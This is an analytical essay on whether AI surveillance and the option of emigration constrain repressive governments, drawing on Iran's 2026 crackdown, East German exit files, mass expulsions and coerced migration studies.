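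The government used the cameras to detect uncovered hair, so their failure to prevent an uprising is weak evidence about systems designed to predict one. The government's decision to suspend almost all digital communications during the worst of the killing is better evidence. The blackout lasted about five months, the longest nationwide shutdown on record, and must have left any software that analyses people's messages with little to analyse. A government confident that its surveillance could identify the organisers would have had less reason to impose it.

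### How many people died in Iran

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the Iranian death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The number seems to come from TIME magazine, which cited two senior Health Ministry officials and a compilation of hospital data. Nobody had independently verified it when The Jerusalem Post reported it in January. Iran Human Rights' *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions* also relied partly on Health Ministry sources, who put the dead for 8 to 12 January at about 3,500, including state forces.

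The Iranian government puts the death toll from its crackdown on protests at 3,117. By September, the Norway-based group Iran Human Rights had listed more than 4,200 names, which it presented as a minimum. At least 3,356 of those people died on 8 and 9 January. *The Crimson Winter*, by the US-based activist network HRANA, records 7,007 confirmed deaths in the first 50 days: 6,488 adult protesters, 236 children, 76 other civilians and 207 members of government forces. HRANA's counts were accurate in earlier unrest, according to Gulf News' *Death toll from Iran's crackdown on protests rises beyond 7,000, activists say* (2026).

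HRANA had another 11,744 cases under review. The total would be 18,751 if all of them proved to be deaths, but many probably will not. In late January the Center for Human Rights in Iran reported 6,479 confirmed deaths and 17,091 cases under review, apparently HRANA's figures. Over the following weeks the number under review fell by more than 5,000, while the confirmed total rose by only about 500. Some of the cases no longer in either count may have been duplicates.

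On the other hand, the blackout and threats against families must have kept many deaths off every list. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026) gives estimates of 12,000 to 20,000 dead by mid-January. The UN mission gave no total, but it had strong grounds to believe that the real figure was significantly higher than the Iranian government's, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN* (2026). A toll between 7,000 and 20,000 fits this evidence better than 30,000 does, though nobody can rule out the higher number. Even if the lowest of these counts is right, the government had to resort to mass shooting.

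### Replies to the calibration dilemma

The simplest reply is that AI will become more accurate. If the system were right 99.99% of the time, it would flag all ten threats and about 100 innocent people. The police could easily investigate 110 people. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that better AI cannot eliminate the trade-off, but it can make errors rare enough for a government to accept.

Even the 99% system may be more useful than their example suggests, because the government can raise the threshold. Suppose the scores of innocent people and of real threats each follow a bell curve, with the same spread, placed so that one threshold gives 99% accuracy for both groups. Raising that threshold produces these results:

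| Threshold | Real threats flagged, out of 10 | Innocent people flagged, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| Higher | 8.2 | 100 |
| Higher still | 6.5 | 10 |

The government can eliminate 99% of its false alarms by accepting that it will miss fewer than two of the ten threats. Real scores are unlikely to fit a bell curve this well, because some harmless people, including novelists, historians of revolution and those with a strange sense of humour, will look more suspicious than the curve predicts. The threats the government misses could also be the ones that matter most.

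Another reply is that AI can check the alerts as well as raise them. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that human checking creates a bottleneck. If an officer needs two hours for each of 10,000 alerts, that is 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten officers. AI agents could do much of this work by reading suspects' messages and comparing their movements with those of known opponents. If this second check were also 99% accurate, and its errors were independent of the first's, it would cut the false alarms from 10,000 to about 100 and still catch about 9.8 of the ten threats.

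The weak point is the assumption that a second system will catch the first one's mistakes. A second system that reads the same sarcastic messages may misunderstand them in the same way. It also cannot find an organiser who leaves his phone at home and whom the first system never flagged. Checking one system with another deals fairly well with false alarms, but does much less about people who have learned to hide and officials who falsify reports.

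A regime may also not mind the errors. In Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, the police platform gathers biometric, medical, location and communications data. Yet *From Democracies to Autocracies* cites investigations which found that simple rules decided whom to detain, using indicators as arbitrary as a person's emotions or changes in facial expression. Officials there do not seem to have much minded detaining innocent people. False alarms hurt a government when the victims or their sympathisers can do something about it, and a closely guarded minority can do very little.

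The victims might emigrate, which links the dilemma to the external constraint. An inaccurate system adds innocent people to N, the number of people a government targets. With the toy sum's figures, 10,000 false alarms would lead 2,000 people to emigrate and cost the state $4 million in the first year. That is a small amount for most governments, and it would be smaller still if those people could not leave.

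Predicting who will become an opponent is much harder than recognising someone the state already knows. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at recognition. Moscow police used the metro's face-recognition system to detain 141 people over protests in 2022, and many residents with a record of protesting said that officers arrested them before big public holidays. The same technology can compare a traveller's face with a list of people the government does not want to leave the country.

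## Does the possibility of leaving restrain rulers?

Gibbon thought a tyrant would behave better if his subjects could escape him. Researchers have tested this most closely in East Germany. Neighbouring West Germany was richer and freer, spoke the same language and gave citizenship to any East German who arrived. East German officials also kept long files on everyone who asked to leave, and those files survived the state's collapse.

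### The Wall

East Germany's communist government did not mind emigration at first, because it hoped to be rid of "fascist remnants". But 2.7 million people left between 1949 and 1961, about 15% of the original population, and the young and well educated were especially likely to go. Officials warned that the losses endangered the country's industrial plans. The exodus also embarrassed a government that claimed socialism was the better system.

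Rulers can respond to the threat of exit by stopping people from leaving instead of treating them better. East Germany, which was losing more than 200,000 people a year, declared emigration illegal in 1952 and began to fortify its border with West Germany. People then left through Berlin, where they could still cross into the western half, until the government built a wall around West Berlin in August 1961. After that, emigration fell to between 25,000 and 40,000 a year.

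The possibility of leaving restrains rulers only while they are unable or unwilling to take it away. Emigration hurt East Germany, but its government responded by making it harder to leave. Ireland also came to see emigration as a threat to its existence as a state, but reacted very differently. A small country can keep many of its people by providing public goods that they would miss elsewhere. East Germany, however, had the troops to close its border and the approval of its patron, the Soviet Union.

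Foreign governments later pressured East Germany into letting more people leave. In the early 1980s Western countries cut off credit to the socialist states over Poland's crackdown on the Solidarity trade union, and East Germany came close to bankruptcy. West Germany offered it two loans of a billion marks each, on conditions that included easier emigration and the removal of automatic shooting devices from the border. The Soviet Union, which wanted a disarmament agreement with the West, pushed in the same direction. East Germany had accepted a right to travel by joining the United Nations in 1973 and signing the Helsinki Accords in 1975, but had done little about it. In September 1983, when it needed the money, it published rules under which people could apply to join relatives abroad. Applications rose from about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984, and 74,000 people left that year, more than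 twice the usual number.

In the toy formula's terms, a foreign penalty (p · S) raised the share of people who could leave (e). But West Germany had unusual leverage and wanted the emigrants, and few other countries would pay a neighbour to send them more people.

### How flight fed protest in 1989

In his 1970 book, Hirschman treated exit (leaving) and voice (protest) mainly as alternatives, since a person who has left does not join a demonstration. But in 1989, large numbers of East Germans fled to the West while growing crowds demonstrated in the cities, and the combination brought down the regime. Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig, pointed out that these events contradicted Hirschman's view, and Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, accepted that the relationship was more complicated.

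Some demonstrators chanted "We want out" and others "We're staying here". Activists told Hirschman in 1992 that "We're staying here" could mean "we are staying although we don't like it" or "you won't get rid of us". The latter was a threat to a government used to solving its problems by letting critics leave. The two groups were sometimes at odds: in September 1989 a West Berlin newspaper reported that they had marched separately in Leipzig, and a reform group begged people in print not to leave.

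Emigration encouraged protest partly by showing people how many others were unhappy, but it could also weaken protest. In *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, Pfaff used detailed records of the demonstrations to argue that emigration stimulated protest only up to a certain level. Places that had lost more people earlier in the 1980s seem to have had smaller protests in 1989. This may be consistent with Hirschman's account if the earlier emigrants left quietly, a household at a time, and included the local opposition's organisers. Everybody knew about the emigration of 1989, and it happened too fast for the government to choose who left.

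The government still tried to choose who could leave. On the evening of 9 November, crowds gathered at the Berlin Wall, wrongly believing that the border was open. Superiors told the commander of one crossing to find the more aggressive people, write down their names and let them through with a stamp that would bar them from returning, but this had failed by the end of the night.

East Germany's leaders had more to lose from democratization than other communist leaders did. Polish and Hungarian leaders could hold elections and still hope to protect some of their interests, because their countries would continue to exist. A democratic East Germany had little reason to remain separate from West Germany. Mass flight was therefore more dangerous there than it would be for most dictatorships, whose emigrants cannot move to a richer neighboring state of the same nation.

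Mueller, in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989*, questions whether exit and protest are separate under authoritarian rule, where leaving together is often the only collective action open to ordinary people. She describes East Germans leaving together in various ways throughout the years of the Wall.

### Where emigrants go

Miller and Peters (2018) sought a more general answer in *Restraining the Huddled Masses*, using half a century of data on migration between pairs of countries. They estimated how much emigration to expect from each country, and to which destinations, based on geographic and socioeconomic characteristics that they treated as outside the ruler's control. For example, people in a poor country beside a rich democracy will tend to move to that democracy whatever their ruler wants. They did this because comparing actual emigration with the fate of governments would be misleading,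 since rulers control how many people leave and a collapsing regime drives people out.

One study found that autocracies are more likely to become democracies when their emigrants go disproportionately to democracies, and that autocrats respond by restricting emigration. By contrast, a large expected flow of economic emigrants predicts that the autocrat survives and lets people leave more freely.

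The first finding suggests a slower way for exit to reduce repression than the one Gibbon had in mind. *The Death and Life of State Repression* found that spells of repression ended mostly through democratisation. If contact with emigrants in free countries makes democratisation more likely, emigration may help to end repression even where no ruler ever softened his behaviour for fear of losing people. However, a country whose emigrants are likely to go to democracies often has other ties to them. It may trade with them, receive their broadcasts or depend on them for loans, as East Germany did. Predicting emigration from geography removes the ruler's choices from the comparison, but it does not entirely separate emigration from these influences.

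A dictator can welcome the departure of people who leave to find work, because they reduce unemployment at home, send money back and may later bring investment.

Remittances, the money emigrants send home, can also hurt a ruler. Peters, in *Overseas Voting Isn't the Only Way Migration Affects Democracy*, writes that they can free the families who receive them to take part in politics and support opposition parties. A household that depends on an official for a job or a food parcel has to be careful, but it can be less so if a son sends money from Toronto. Peters also says that emigrants tend to be wealthier, better educated and more supportive of democracy than those who stay, so their departure gives the ruler a friendlier population. Even so, she expects the ideas and money they send home to provide a strong basis for reform. That probably depends on who controls the money. Remittances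 also supply many poor governments with foreign currency, and a state that takes a large cut, or pays its police with the proceeds, may gain more than the opposition does.

### Choosing who may leave

About 82% of autocracies fall between sealing their borders, as North Korea and Eritrea do, and letting everyone leave. Over roughly the past fifteen years, two-thirds have used exit visas, no-travel lists or other restrictions, usually on passports. The Varieties of Democracy project, which rates countries on political freedoms, records at least some limits on foreign travel or emigration in 79% of autocracies and 4% of democracies.

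The possibility of leaving tends to restrain rulers least where repression is worst, because the most repressive governments also tend to restrict exit. *Understanding Emigration Policy Variation in Authoritarian Regimes* (Sitaula, 2025) compared authoritarian regimes from 1946 to 2010 and found that those relying heavily on repression had tighter exit controls, while those that bought support with jobs and favours were more permissive. Regimes that concentrated power in one leader also had strict controls. The causation could run either way, since a government may close the exits because it plans to be brutal, or become more brutal because nobody can leave.

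Most autocracies let some citizens leave and hold others back. When they let opponents leave to get rid of them, it relieves political pressure at home. China took the artist Ai Weiwei's passport in 2011 during a crackdown on critics, then returned it four years later and let him travel.

Fidel Castro's government controlled who left Cuba for the United States in the Mariel boatlift of 1980. It sent thousands of current and former political prisoners, along with some 10,000 protesters who had occupied Peru's embassy in Havana. It also sent some criminals, mentally ill people and invalids, whose care the United States would then have to pay for. Other Cubans could apply to leave only if relatives came from the United States to collect them.

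In the 1970s the Soviet Union let hundreds of thousands of Jews leave, partly to reduce Jewish protest without mass arrests. In 1974 the US Congress passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which made normal trade relations with communist countries depend on their allowing emigration. Jewish emigration and Soviet trade with America tended to rise together. The amendment may have caused this, though both would also have risen whenever relations between the two governments improved. A government that can exchange its citizens' departure for trade also has an incentive to keep some of them waiting. West Germany paid ransoms for East Germans, especially political prisoners, in perhaps 5% of approved emigration cases.

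Both Cuba and the Soviet Union punished people for applying to leave. Cuban officials organised mobs to beat applicants and throw eggs at them, and the Soviet authorities dismissed Jewish applicants from their jobs and expelled their children from university. Even a government that wants dissidents gone has a reason to punish applicants, because if leaving were easy, people with no political views would pretend to be dissidents. Suppose a citizen values life abroad at g, expects approval with probability q, and would lose k from being punished for applying. She applies only if qg > k. Raising k discourages people who are only mildly discontented and leaves those determined enough to endure the punishment.

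When people must apply for exit visas, the police don't need software to work out who dislikes them, because the applicants identify themselves. Nearly all applicants are unhappy, so a list of them contains far fewer false alarms than the surveillance system in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* produces. However, the list misses opponents who want to stay.

### What the East German files contain

The cases of Mariel and the Soviet Jews do not show whether governments picked opponents to leave or whether opponents were just more eager to go. Distinguishing the two requires knowing who applied to leave and failed. Political scientists therefore randomly sampled 600 of the nearly 28,000 files in East Berlin's civilian archive that had been open at some point in the 1980s. Of these, 540 were emigration applications, totaling more than 20,000 pages.

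The researchers recorded whether the state had noted any active opposition, such as joining a protest, contacting a Western journalist or embassy, or leaving the party for political reasons. They compared applicants of the same sex, age and occupational level who had applied in the same year. They also controlled for the thickness of each applicant's file, because officials who look harder at someone will find more opposition.

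The government approved 29% of first applications. Active opposition raised an applicant's chance of approval by about 12 percentage points, an increase of roughly half, and the most threatening kinds raised it by 20 points. Privately disliking socialism made no difference. The effect of active opposition nearly tripled between first applications and fourth or later ones, so the government was most willing to release opponents who kept applying.

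Opposition also raised the chance of surveillance or imprisonment by 15.5 percentage points, and the most threatening kinds raised it by 23 points. In all, the authorities watched or imprisoned almost 59% of first-time applicants.

Applicants over 60 had a better than 60% chance of being allowed to leave, compared with about 25% for everyone else. Professionals, at the top of a four-step occupational scale, were less than half as likely to be approved as the unemployed, at the bottom. In one file, an official refused to release medical staff because losing a doctor or nurse would harm the sick. Professionals were also about 18 percentage points less likely than the unemployed to face surveillance or prison after applying.

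Only about 5% of applicants were professionals, fewer than 30 people in the sample, and education and industry had no clear effect after controlling for occupation. The files cover one city and count as opposition only what the police recorded. Some applicants also became dissidents in order to get out, so it is unclear how many were opponents before they wanted to leave. The data still show how the government treated people it regarded as opponents, and internal orders are consistent with this. From 1977 a secret directive allowed the release of people hostile to the regime. Erich Mielke, who ran the Stasi, the secret police, complained to colleagues that political prisoners were "eating our food" and asked why they shouldn't leave.

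These files complicate the simple theory. The toy calculation assumed that the 20,000 people who leave are each worth $2,000 a year to the state, so their departure costs it $40 million. Suppose instead that 16,000 of them are workers worth $3,750 each and 4,000 are opponents, each of whom costs the state $5,000 a year to watch. The average is still $2,000, and if everyone leaves the state still loses

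16,000 × $3,750 − 4,000 × $5,000 = $40 million.

But if the government holds back the workers and releases the opponents, emigration becomes a cheap form of repression instead of a penalty for it. The government gains $20 million a year, minus what it spends on exit control.

Opponents could change this from abroad by broadcasting home, raising money and lobbying foreign governments. In 1961 the United States armed a brigade of Cuban exiles to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, which is about as far as a host country is likely to go. Castro stayed in power. Exiles generally do a regime less damage than they would if they organised at home.

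### Letting people go can backfire

East Germany hoped that the 1984 wave of departures would settle the emigration question by removing criminals, troublemakers and the most persistent applicants. Prosecutors' crime records for each county, compared before and after the wave, show that the policy succeeded at first. In 1985, offences connected with crossing the border fell by about 15% in counties that had lost many people, relative to counties that had lost few, and other political offences fell by about 13%. Theft, assault and other ordinary crimes also fell.

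From 1987 border offences moved in the opposite direction. In the counties that had lost the most people, they were more than 200% higher than the comparison would predict over all the years after the wave. Petitions about exit visas, which applicants sent to the government to show their determination, rose by about half. An internal report estimated that each permitted exit produced one or two new applicants.

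Part of the reason is chain migration. Someone with a brother in Hamburg had a place to stay, a reason to go and, under the 1983 rules, grounds to apply. People had also learned that the state released those who made trouble, so anyone who wanted to leave had a reason to cause trouble. Hirschman's 1993 essay gives a much older parallel from Cuba, where after 1880 slaves took their owners to court for breaking new rules on their treatment and won their freedom that way instead of running away. The historian Rebecca Scott called this "voice in pursuit of exit".

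The police were probably not just catching more people, because successful illegal crossings also rose, from about 3,450 a year before the wave to 5,550 after it, by West German figures. The fall in ordinary crime is less certain. It disappears when measured per person, so some of it may only reflect a smaller population.

Two or three years of relief can still be worth a lot to a dictator worried about the next few months. The East German government knew that more people wanted to leave and did not change its policy. But the records suggest that selective emigration works less well the longer a government uses it, at least where emigrants can easily write home.

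### Whose departure matters

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned Hirschman's ideas into a game between a government and one citizen. The government has taken something worth 1 from her. She can put up with it for a payoff of 0, leave for a payoff of E, or protest at a cost of c. The government values her continued loyalty, including her work, taxes and political support, at L.

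Suppose the citizen protests and the government ignores her. If E is above 0, she leaves, and the government is left with the 1 it took. If it gives back what it took, it keeps her and gets L, so it gives way only if L is greater than 1. If E is 0 or less, she stays whatever happens, and the government ignores her because that brings it 1 + L instead of L. The government therefore yields only to someone who would really leave and whom it needs more than the thing it took. Protest is worth her trouble only if E is no greater than 1 − c. If E is higher, she leaves without protesting, even though the government might have given in.

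These conditions fit East Germany quite well. In the 1950s a young engineer could earn more in the West and risked prison for protesting at home, so he left, and the government learned of his complaint too late to address it. After 1961 the state needed its doctors as much as before, but most of them could no longer leave. Pensioners could, which suited the state because it saved on their pensions.

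Clark and colleagues use the Wallenberg family, which controlled about 40% of the Swedish stock market, as an example of an actor that meets both conditions. Swedish governments, even under the Social Democrats, kept taxes on invested capital low because the family could move its money abroad, and it did not have to threaten to do so. The Wallenbergs were not being repressed, though, so the example is limited to tax policy.

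The model assumes that people who want to protest together have already organised, and that the government knows how angry they are. In practice, having nowhere to go can make people organise. If a ruler multiplies the price of water, people have to keep buying it, and the first small protests may show him how angry they are and lead him to back down long before they could overthrow him. On this view, rulers may listen to people who can leave very easily and to people who can't leave at all, but not to those in between, whose most active neighbours emigrate. East Germany does not strongly support this view, since its people spent 28 years behind the Wall and revolted in the year that others found a way round it.

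The East German government also made small concessions to people who tried to leave. It commonly responded to a first application by pressing the applicant to withdraw it and promising better housing or a better job. Some of those who accepted presumably received a flat. The government was less likely to let professionals leave than other applicants, but it also punished them less often, which suggests that being needed protected them even when they could not leave.

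The possibility of leaving restrains rulers most when the people who might leave have scarce skills or movable money and other countries are eager to admit them. Ordinary workers can have the same effect if enough of them go at once, as they did from East Germany before 1961. But governments mostly repress other people, such as dissidents, unpopular minorities and the poor, whom they would often be glad to lose and whom few countries want. The possibility that these people will leave restrains a ruler mainly when their treatment also frightens off people he needs, or when the countries that have to take them in object.

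## Do other states act when a government drives people out?

When a government wants people gone, the only outside pressure left is the reaction of other states. The hardest test of that pressure is mass expulsion, in which a government removes an ethnic, racial, religious or national group from the country without reviewing individual cases or allowing a right to return.

*Introducing the Government-Sponsored Mass Expulsion Dataset* (Garrity 2022) lists 139 mass expulsions between 1900 and 2020, affecting over 30 million people. It leaves out policies of genocide, massacre and forced assimilation, though these often accompany expulsion.

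*Why Do Mass Expulsions Still Happen?* (Garrity, 2023) reports an average of 1.56 expulsions a year over the last fifty years, or about 78 since 1970, compared with about 61 in the seventy years before. But only 24 took place between 2000 and 2020, so the rate seems to have peaked at nearly two a year in the last decades of the twentieth century and dropped to a little over one. The number of independent states also roughly tripled after 1945, so the average government has probably become less likely to expel people.

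International law changed over the same period. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gave people a right to return to their own country, the Refugee Convention (1951) forbade states to send refugees back to danger, and the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (1998) made deportation a crime against humanity. Garrity finds that hardly anyone enforces these rules, because prosecutors and courts have few resources and spend them on worse atrocities. Even so, governments have adapted, and only 12 expulsions since 1950 have targeted citizens alone. Expelling governments now usually remove citizens along with foreigners, and when foreigners are the main target, they can call the expulsion immigration policy. International law also forbids expelling foreigners as a group without examining each case.

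According to Garrity's 2022 article for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, democracies carried out 17% of the expulsions since 1900, authoritarian governments 37%, and governments with features of both 46%.

### Expulsions that other governments approved

The great powers approved some of the largest expulsions. In 1923 Greece and Turkey signed a convention at Lausanne that uprooted about 1.5 million people: over a million Orthodox Christians from Turkey and 500,000 Muslims from Greece. The exchange was compulsory, and those who had already fled could not return. Garrity counts it among 19 population "transfers" or "exchanges" in early twentieth-century Europe. The great powers and the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, thought that mixed populations caused wars and that separating them would bring peace. In 1945 the Allies applied the same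 idea to between nine and 12 million Germans in Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, agreeing at Potsdam that their expulsion should be "orderly and humane".

Those Germans make up roughly a third of the people in Garrity's count. The countries that had to take people in could not object much, since Germany had surrendered and Greece had just lost a war to Turkey. So in the first half of the century, other states often helped governments drive people out.

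The Soviet Union drove people from their homes without needing another state to take them in. Between 1937 and 1944, Stalin's government deported whole nationalities within its own borders, sending them by train to Central Asia and Siberia. They included Koreans from the Pacific coast, Volga Germans, Crimean Tatars and about half a million Chechens and Ingush. A large share died on the way or during the hungry first years. Garrity's dataset covers only expulsions across a border, so it omits these deportations. No foreign government had refugees to house, and the state did not publicly announce that it had abolished the Chechen and Crimean Tatar republics until June 1946, more than two years after the people were removed. Khrushchev let the Chechens return home in the 1950s. This fits Caplan's view that relief came from a dictator's successors, and the refugee externality played no part.

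### Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria

On 4 August 1972 Idi Amin, Uganda's president, gave the country's Asians 90 days to leave. He expelled an estimated 50,000 to 80,000 people, nearly 20,000 of them Ugandan citizens. Each could take $120 and a limited weight of belongings. Many had British passports that did not automatically let them into Britain.

Amin also tried to use the Asians he was expelling as leverage. The political scientist Kelly Greenhill says he told Britain he might spare those with British passports if it did not cut its military and financial aid (interview in Nahabedian 2025, *Dr. Kelly Greenhill on the Weaponization of Migration*). Britain considered various schemes to change his mind, some covert, according to *The British government, Idi Amin and the expulsion of British Asians*. Amin refused even to extend the deadline.

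Uganda's economy collapsed after the expulsion, because the Asians had run much of the country's trade and professions. In terms of the toy formula, nearly all of them left (a high e) and they were valuable people (a high v). But Amin's military allies got the shops and the incomes, and the expulsion was popular, so he did not need the support of the people who lost most. Tanzania's army drove him out in 1979, after he had attacked Tanzania.

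Kenya also had a South Asian minority that did well in business under British rule, and many Kenyans resented it for the same reasons, but Kenya did not expel them all. Garrity (2022) uses this contrast in *Disorderly And Inhumane* to look for what holds governments back. The study compares four pairs of governments that had the same motive to expel a group, where only one of each pair did so. If the motive and the setting are alike, then whatever else differs between the two governments may be what held one of them back. Another of the pairs, according to Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, is Nigeria, which expelled African migrants, and South Africa, which did not, despite similar pressures.

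Garrity finds that the government's allies at home and abroad, the state regarded as the targeted group's homeland, and the international community can each enable or deter an expulsion. She told Omnia that much of the literature treats the international community as a force for good, but that it could be "on both sides". Her book *Mass Expulsion*, according to Progressive Geographies' *Meghan M. Garrity, Mass Expulsion* (2026), keeps the same three restraints and divides expulsions by whether they target a supposed security threat or a supposed economic one.

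Unlike statistics on sanctions, this method can detect a government that held back out of fear. But the four pairs include only eight governments, and because each of the three factors can work in either direction, it is hard to imagine a case that would contradict the theory. Garrity also drew much of her evidence from the archives of the UN refugee agency, the Red Cross and the League of Nations, where international organisations are likely to feature prominently.

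Kenya's restraint was also only partial. Khan (2025) describes how its government expelled smaller numbers of white and Asian British citizens in 1964 and 1967. Britain cared most about keeping stable relations with Kenya and protecting the white settlers who cooperated, and it gave the expelled Asians less support. Kenya's new rules on work permits and trading licences then pushed many more Asians to leave. In 1968 Britain, the country best placed to object, rushed through a law that kept most of them out. A homeland state that does not want the people can restrain their expulsion, but it may instead refuse to admit them.

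In 1983 Nigeria expelled over two million West African migrants, and its neighbours made no serious criticism. Garrity attributes this to earlier expulsions by Ghana, Niger and Chad, where many of the migrants went. Another Good Authority article finds that African leaders tended to expel immigrants after economic hardship, which often affects a whole region, so the neighbours may have understood the temptation.

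### How often refugees lead to fighting

Neighbours could also respond with force. *The Externalities of Civil Strife* (Salehyan 2008) tests whether they do, covering 1955 to 2000. The fullest figures are in a conference version, Salehyan (2007). For pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power, Salehyan compared the number of refugees from one state living in the other with whether either started a militarised dispute with the other the following year, meaning that it threatened, displayed or used military force. He controlled for civil wars, democracy, trade, alliances and the balance of power.

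For two neighbouring non-democracies with no refugees and no civil war, the chance that a given one starts a dispute with the other is about 1.2% a year. Hosting 100,000 refugees from the other country nearly doubles that chance, to 2.3%. A civil war in the country that starts the dispute has a smaller effect, raising the chance by 78%. Over ten years, the refugees raise the chance of at least one dispute from about 11% to 21%.

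Salehyan found an increase of about the same size in the chance that the country the refugees fled from starts the dispute. That country may chase opponents over the border or punish the neighbour for sheltering them. When he looked at sudden flows instead of the number of refugees already there, an outflow of 20,000 raised the chance that the country of origin would start a dispute by roughly 85%, but the effect of new arrivals on the host's behaviour was uncertain. He suggests that host governments take time to decide what to do.

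This affects how to read the finding, because a neighbour that threatens a persecuting government is an external constraint, while a persecuting government that attacks its neighbour is exporting its repression. The government of origin is also not always the worse party. In 1996 Rwanda invaded Zaire to break up refugee camps where the forces that had carried out the 1994 genocide had taken control and were rearming. Rwandan troops fired on refugees to drive them home, and some 700,000 had returned by mid-November.

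The number of refugees matters less than one might think. Salehyan used the logarithm of the refugee count, in a model where the yearly chance of a dispute is

P = Φ(a + b · ln(1 + R)),

with R the number of refugees in thousands and Φ the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The two probabilities he reports for host countries imply that a is about −2.26 and b about 0.057. A million refugees would then give a chance of about 3% a year, and ten million about 4%. The first hundred thousand do more than the next 900,000. Some of that comes from his choice of a logarithm, so it is not a finding, but nothing in the results points to a threshold beyond which neighbours reliably act.

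The earlier toy calculation assumed a 5% chance of a foreign response costing $1 billion, falling to 1% with advanced AI. In Salehyan's results, 100,000 refugees add 1.1 percentage points to the chance that the host starts a dispute. Many of these disputes are only threats or troop movements, which cost far less than $1 billion. A government may have several neighbours, though, and they can also respond by non-military means. Still, even before AI, the constraint from foreign force was closer to the 1% figure than to the 5% one.

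### India, Haiti and Kosovo

The clearest case of a neighbour acting is India's invasion of what was then East Pakistan in 1971. In March of that year Pakistan's army began to crush the independence movement there, and ten million people fled to India. Salehyan's statistics leave this case out because he compared each year's disputes with the previous year's refugees. The omission probably makes the effect of refugees on disputes look somewhat smaller than it is.

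India faced nearly every problem a host country can. The government estimated that looking after the refugees for six months would cost about $175 million, and raised taxes on rail and air travel and postage to pay for it. Cholera broke out in the camps. Local labourers resented landowners for hiring refugees at much lower wages, and ethnic minorities in the north-east felt overwhelmed by the arrivals. In May India demanded that Pakistan end the conflict and take the refugees back. Pakistan could hardly agree, since ending its crackdown meant losing the province. India invaded on 3 December, Pakistan surrendered on 16 December, and India told the refugees to return to the new state of Bangladesh by the end of February.

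India might have invaded even without the refugees, since it had fought Pakistan before and stood to gain from seeing it split in two. Salehyan calls the refugees a trigger and a major factor, but not the only reason. Most countries that host millions of refugees do not have both a stronger army than the refugees' home country and a reason to want that country broken up.

The United States acted over far fewer people. In September 1994, as he prepared to send troops to remove Haiti's military rulers, President Clinton said that more than 14,000 refugees were at the Guantanamo naval base and that nearly $200 million had already been spent on them. India had expected to spend less than that in six months on millions of refugees. Haiti's rulers gave way once the troops were on their way, and the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, returned. The chance of a response seems to depend less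 on how many people flee than on whether they head for a powerful country that badly wants them to stop coming.

NATO governments often justified their 1999 bombing campaign in Kosovo, a province of Serbia with an ethnic Albanian majority, as a way to prevent more mass flight from the Balkans. Most of the roughly 850,000 Albanians who fled the province left after the bombing began, as Serbian forces stepped up their expulsions. The intervention did reverse the expulsion, because Serbia gave in and the refugees could return within months. But it was risky, and Greenhill says in an interview with E-International Relations (2023) that every such intervention of the last three decades cost more and displaced more people than anyone had expected.

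A government considering an expulsion can point to many cases in which nothing happened to the government responsible, and to a few in which that government lost a province or its leaders lost power. The danger is real if the victims are likely to go to a much stronger country, but small if they will end up somewhere poor and weak.

### Refugees as a weapon

Greenhill argues in *Weapons of Mass Migration* that a government can gain power from a flow of refugees it causes. She uses the term "coercive engineered migration" for cases where a state creates, manipulates or merely threatens a movement of people to win concessions from another state. The state can threaten to send more people than the target can cope with, or it can use a kind of blackmail that exploits the target's own promises to protect refugees. A democracy that has made such promises, but whose voters do not want to keep them,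 can look hypocritical whatever it does. In the mid-1980s East Germany flew in migrants from Asia and sent them on to West Germany, where angry citizens made their country look racist.

The usually quoted figures for this kind of coercion are 56 attempts between 1951 and 2006, about one a year, with the coercer getting virtually all it wanted in 57% of cases and at least something in nearly 75%. In the E-International Relations interview, the interviewer gives the percentages. Greenhill confirms "at least 56 cases" and later refers to the statistics without correcting them. If the percentages apply to all 56 cases, the coercer got nearly everything in about 32, part of it in ten and nothing in 14.

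Banulescu-Bogdan (2026), in *Weaponized Mass Migration*, told a US congressional committee that there had been more than 85 attempts since 1951 to use mass migration to coerce other states, and that nearly three in four had won the coercer at least part of what it wanted. She credits Greenhill's 2010 and 2016 papers. The count has grown by half, but this does not show that the tactic is spreading, because Greenhill says many of the cases she has added since the first edition of her book are old ones she had not known about. The success rate has barely changed, so it may be the old rate attached to the new count.

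Greenhill doubts that the tactic is as powerful as the rate suggests. Governments use it rarely, and only on targets they think are vulnerable, so most attempts that would fail are never made. People also move in larger numbers or in different directions than the coercer planned. A target can take away the leverage by admitting everyone, which is easier when its voters see the newcomers as similar to themselves. The European Union gave millions of Ukrainians temporary protection within days of Russia's invasion in 2022, and Banulescu-Bogdan thinks this left Russia with nothing to exploit.

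In 2021, Belarus used other countries' citizens, not its own, to retaliate against an external constraint on its repression. It lured Iraqis, Syrians and Afghans to Minsk and bused them to the EU's border to punish the EU for sanctions. The EU had imposed these because Belarus's ruler, Alexander Lukashenko, had brutally put down protests after a flawed election, as Greenhill recounts in *When Migrants Become Weapons* in Foreign Affairs.

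Countries that hold refugees back for richer ones can gain something similar. Greenhill told Nahabedian that while Britain was negotiating to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, there was much less criticism of Rwanda's support for insurgents in Congo. Nicaragua, which let migrants through towards the United States, mainly wanted to be left alone and not pressed to democratise. In the toy formula, fear of refugees is meant to raise p, the chance that other states punish repression. These cases suggest that it can also lower p when a repressive government keeps the refugees away.

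### Afghans in Iran and Pakistan

The largest recent expulsions are of Afghans. By the summer of 2025, more than 1.9 million had returned or been forced to return that year, including over 1.5 million from Iran and more than 300,000 from Pakistan, according to UN experts quoted in ReliefWeb (2025). Not all were deported, since some left under threat and others for their own reasons. Amnesty International's *Millions More Afghans in Iran Facing Expulsion* (2025) reports that Iran forcibly returned over a million in 2025, including some who were born there. The pace of returns rose sharply around Iran's war with Israel that June, when talk of security threats turned many Iranians against Afghans.

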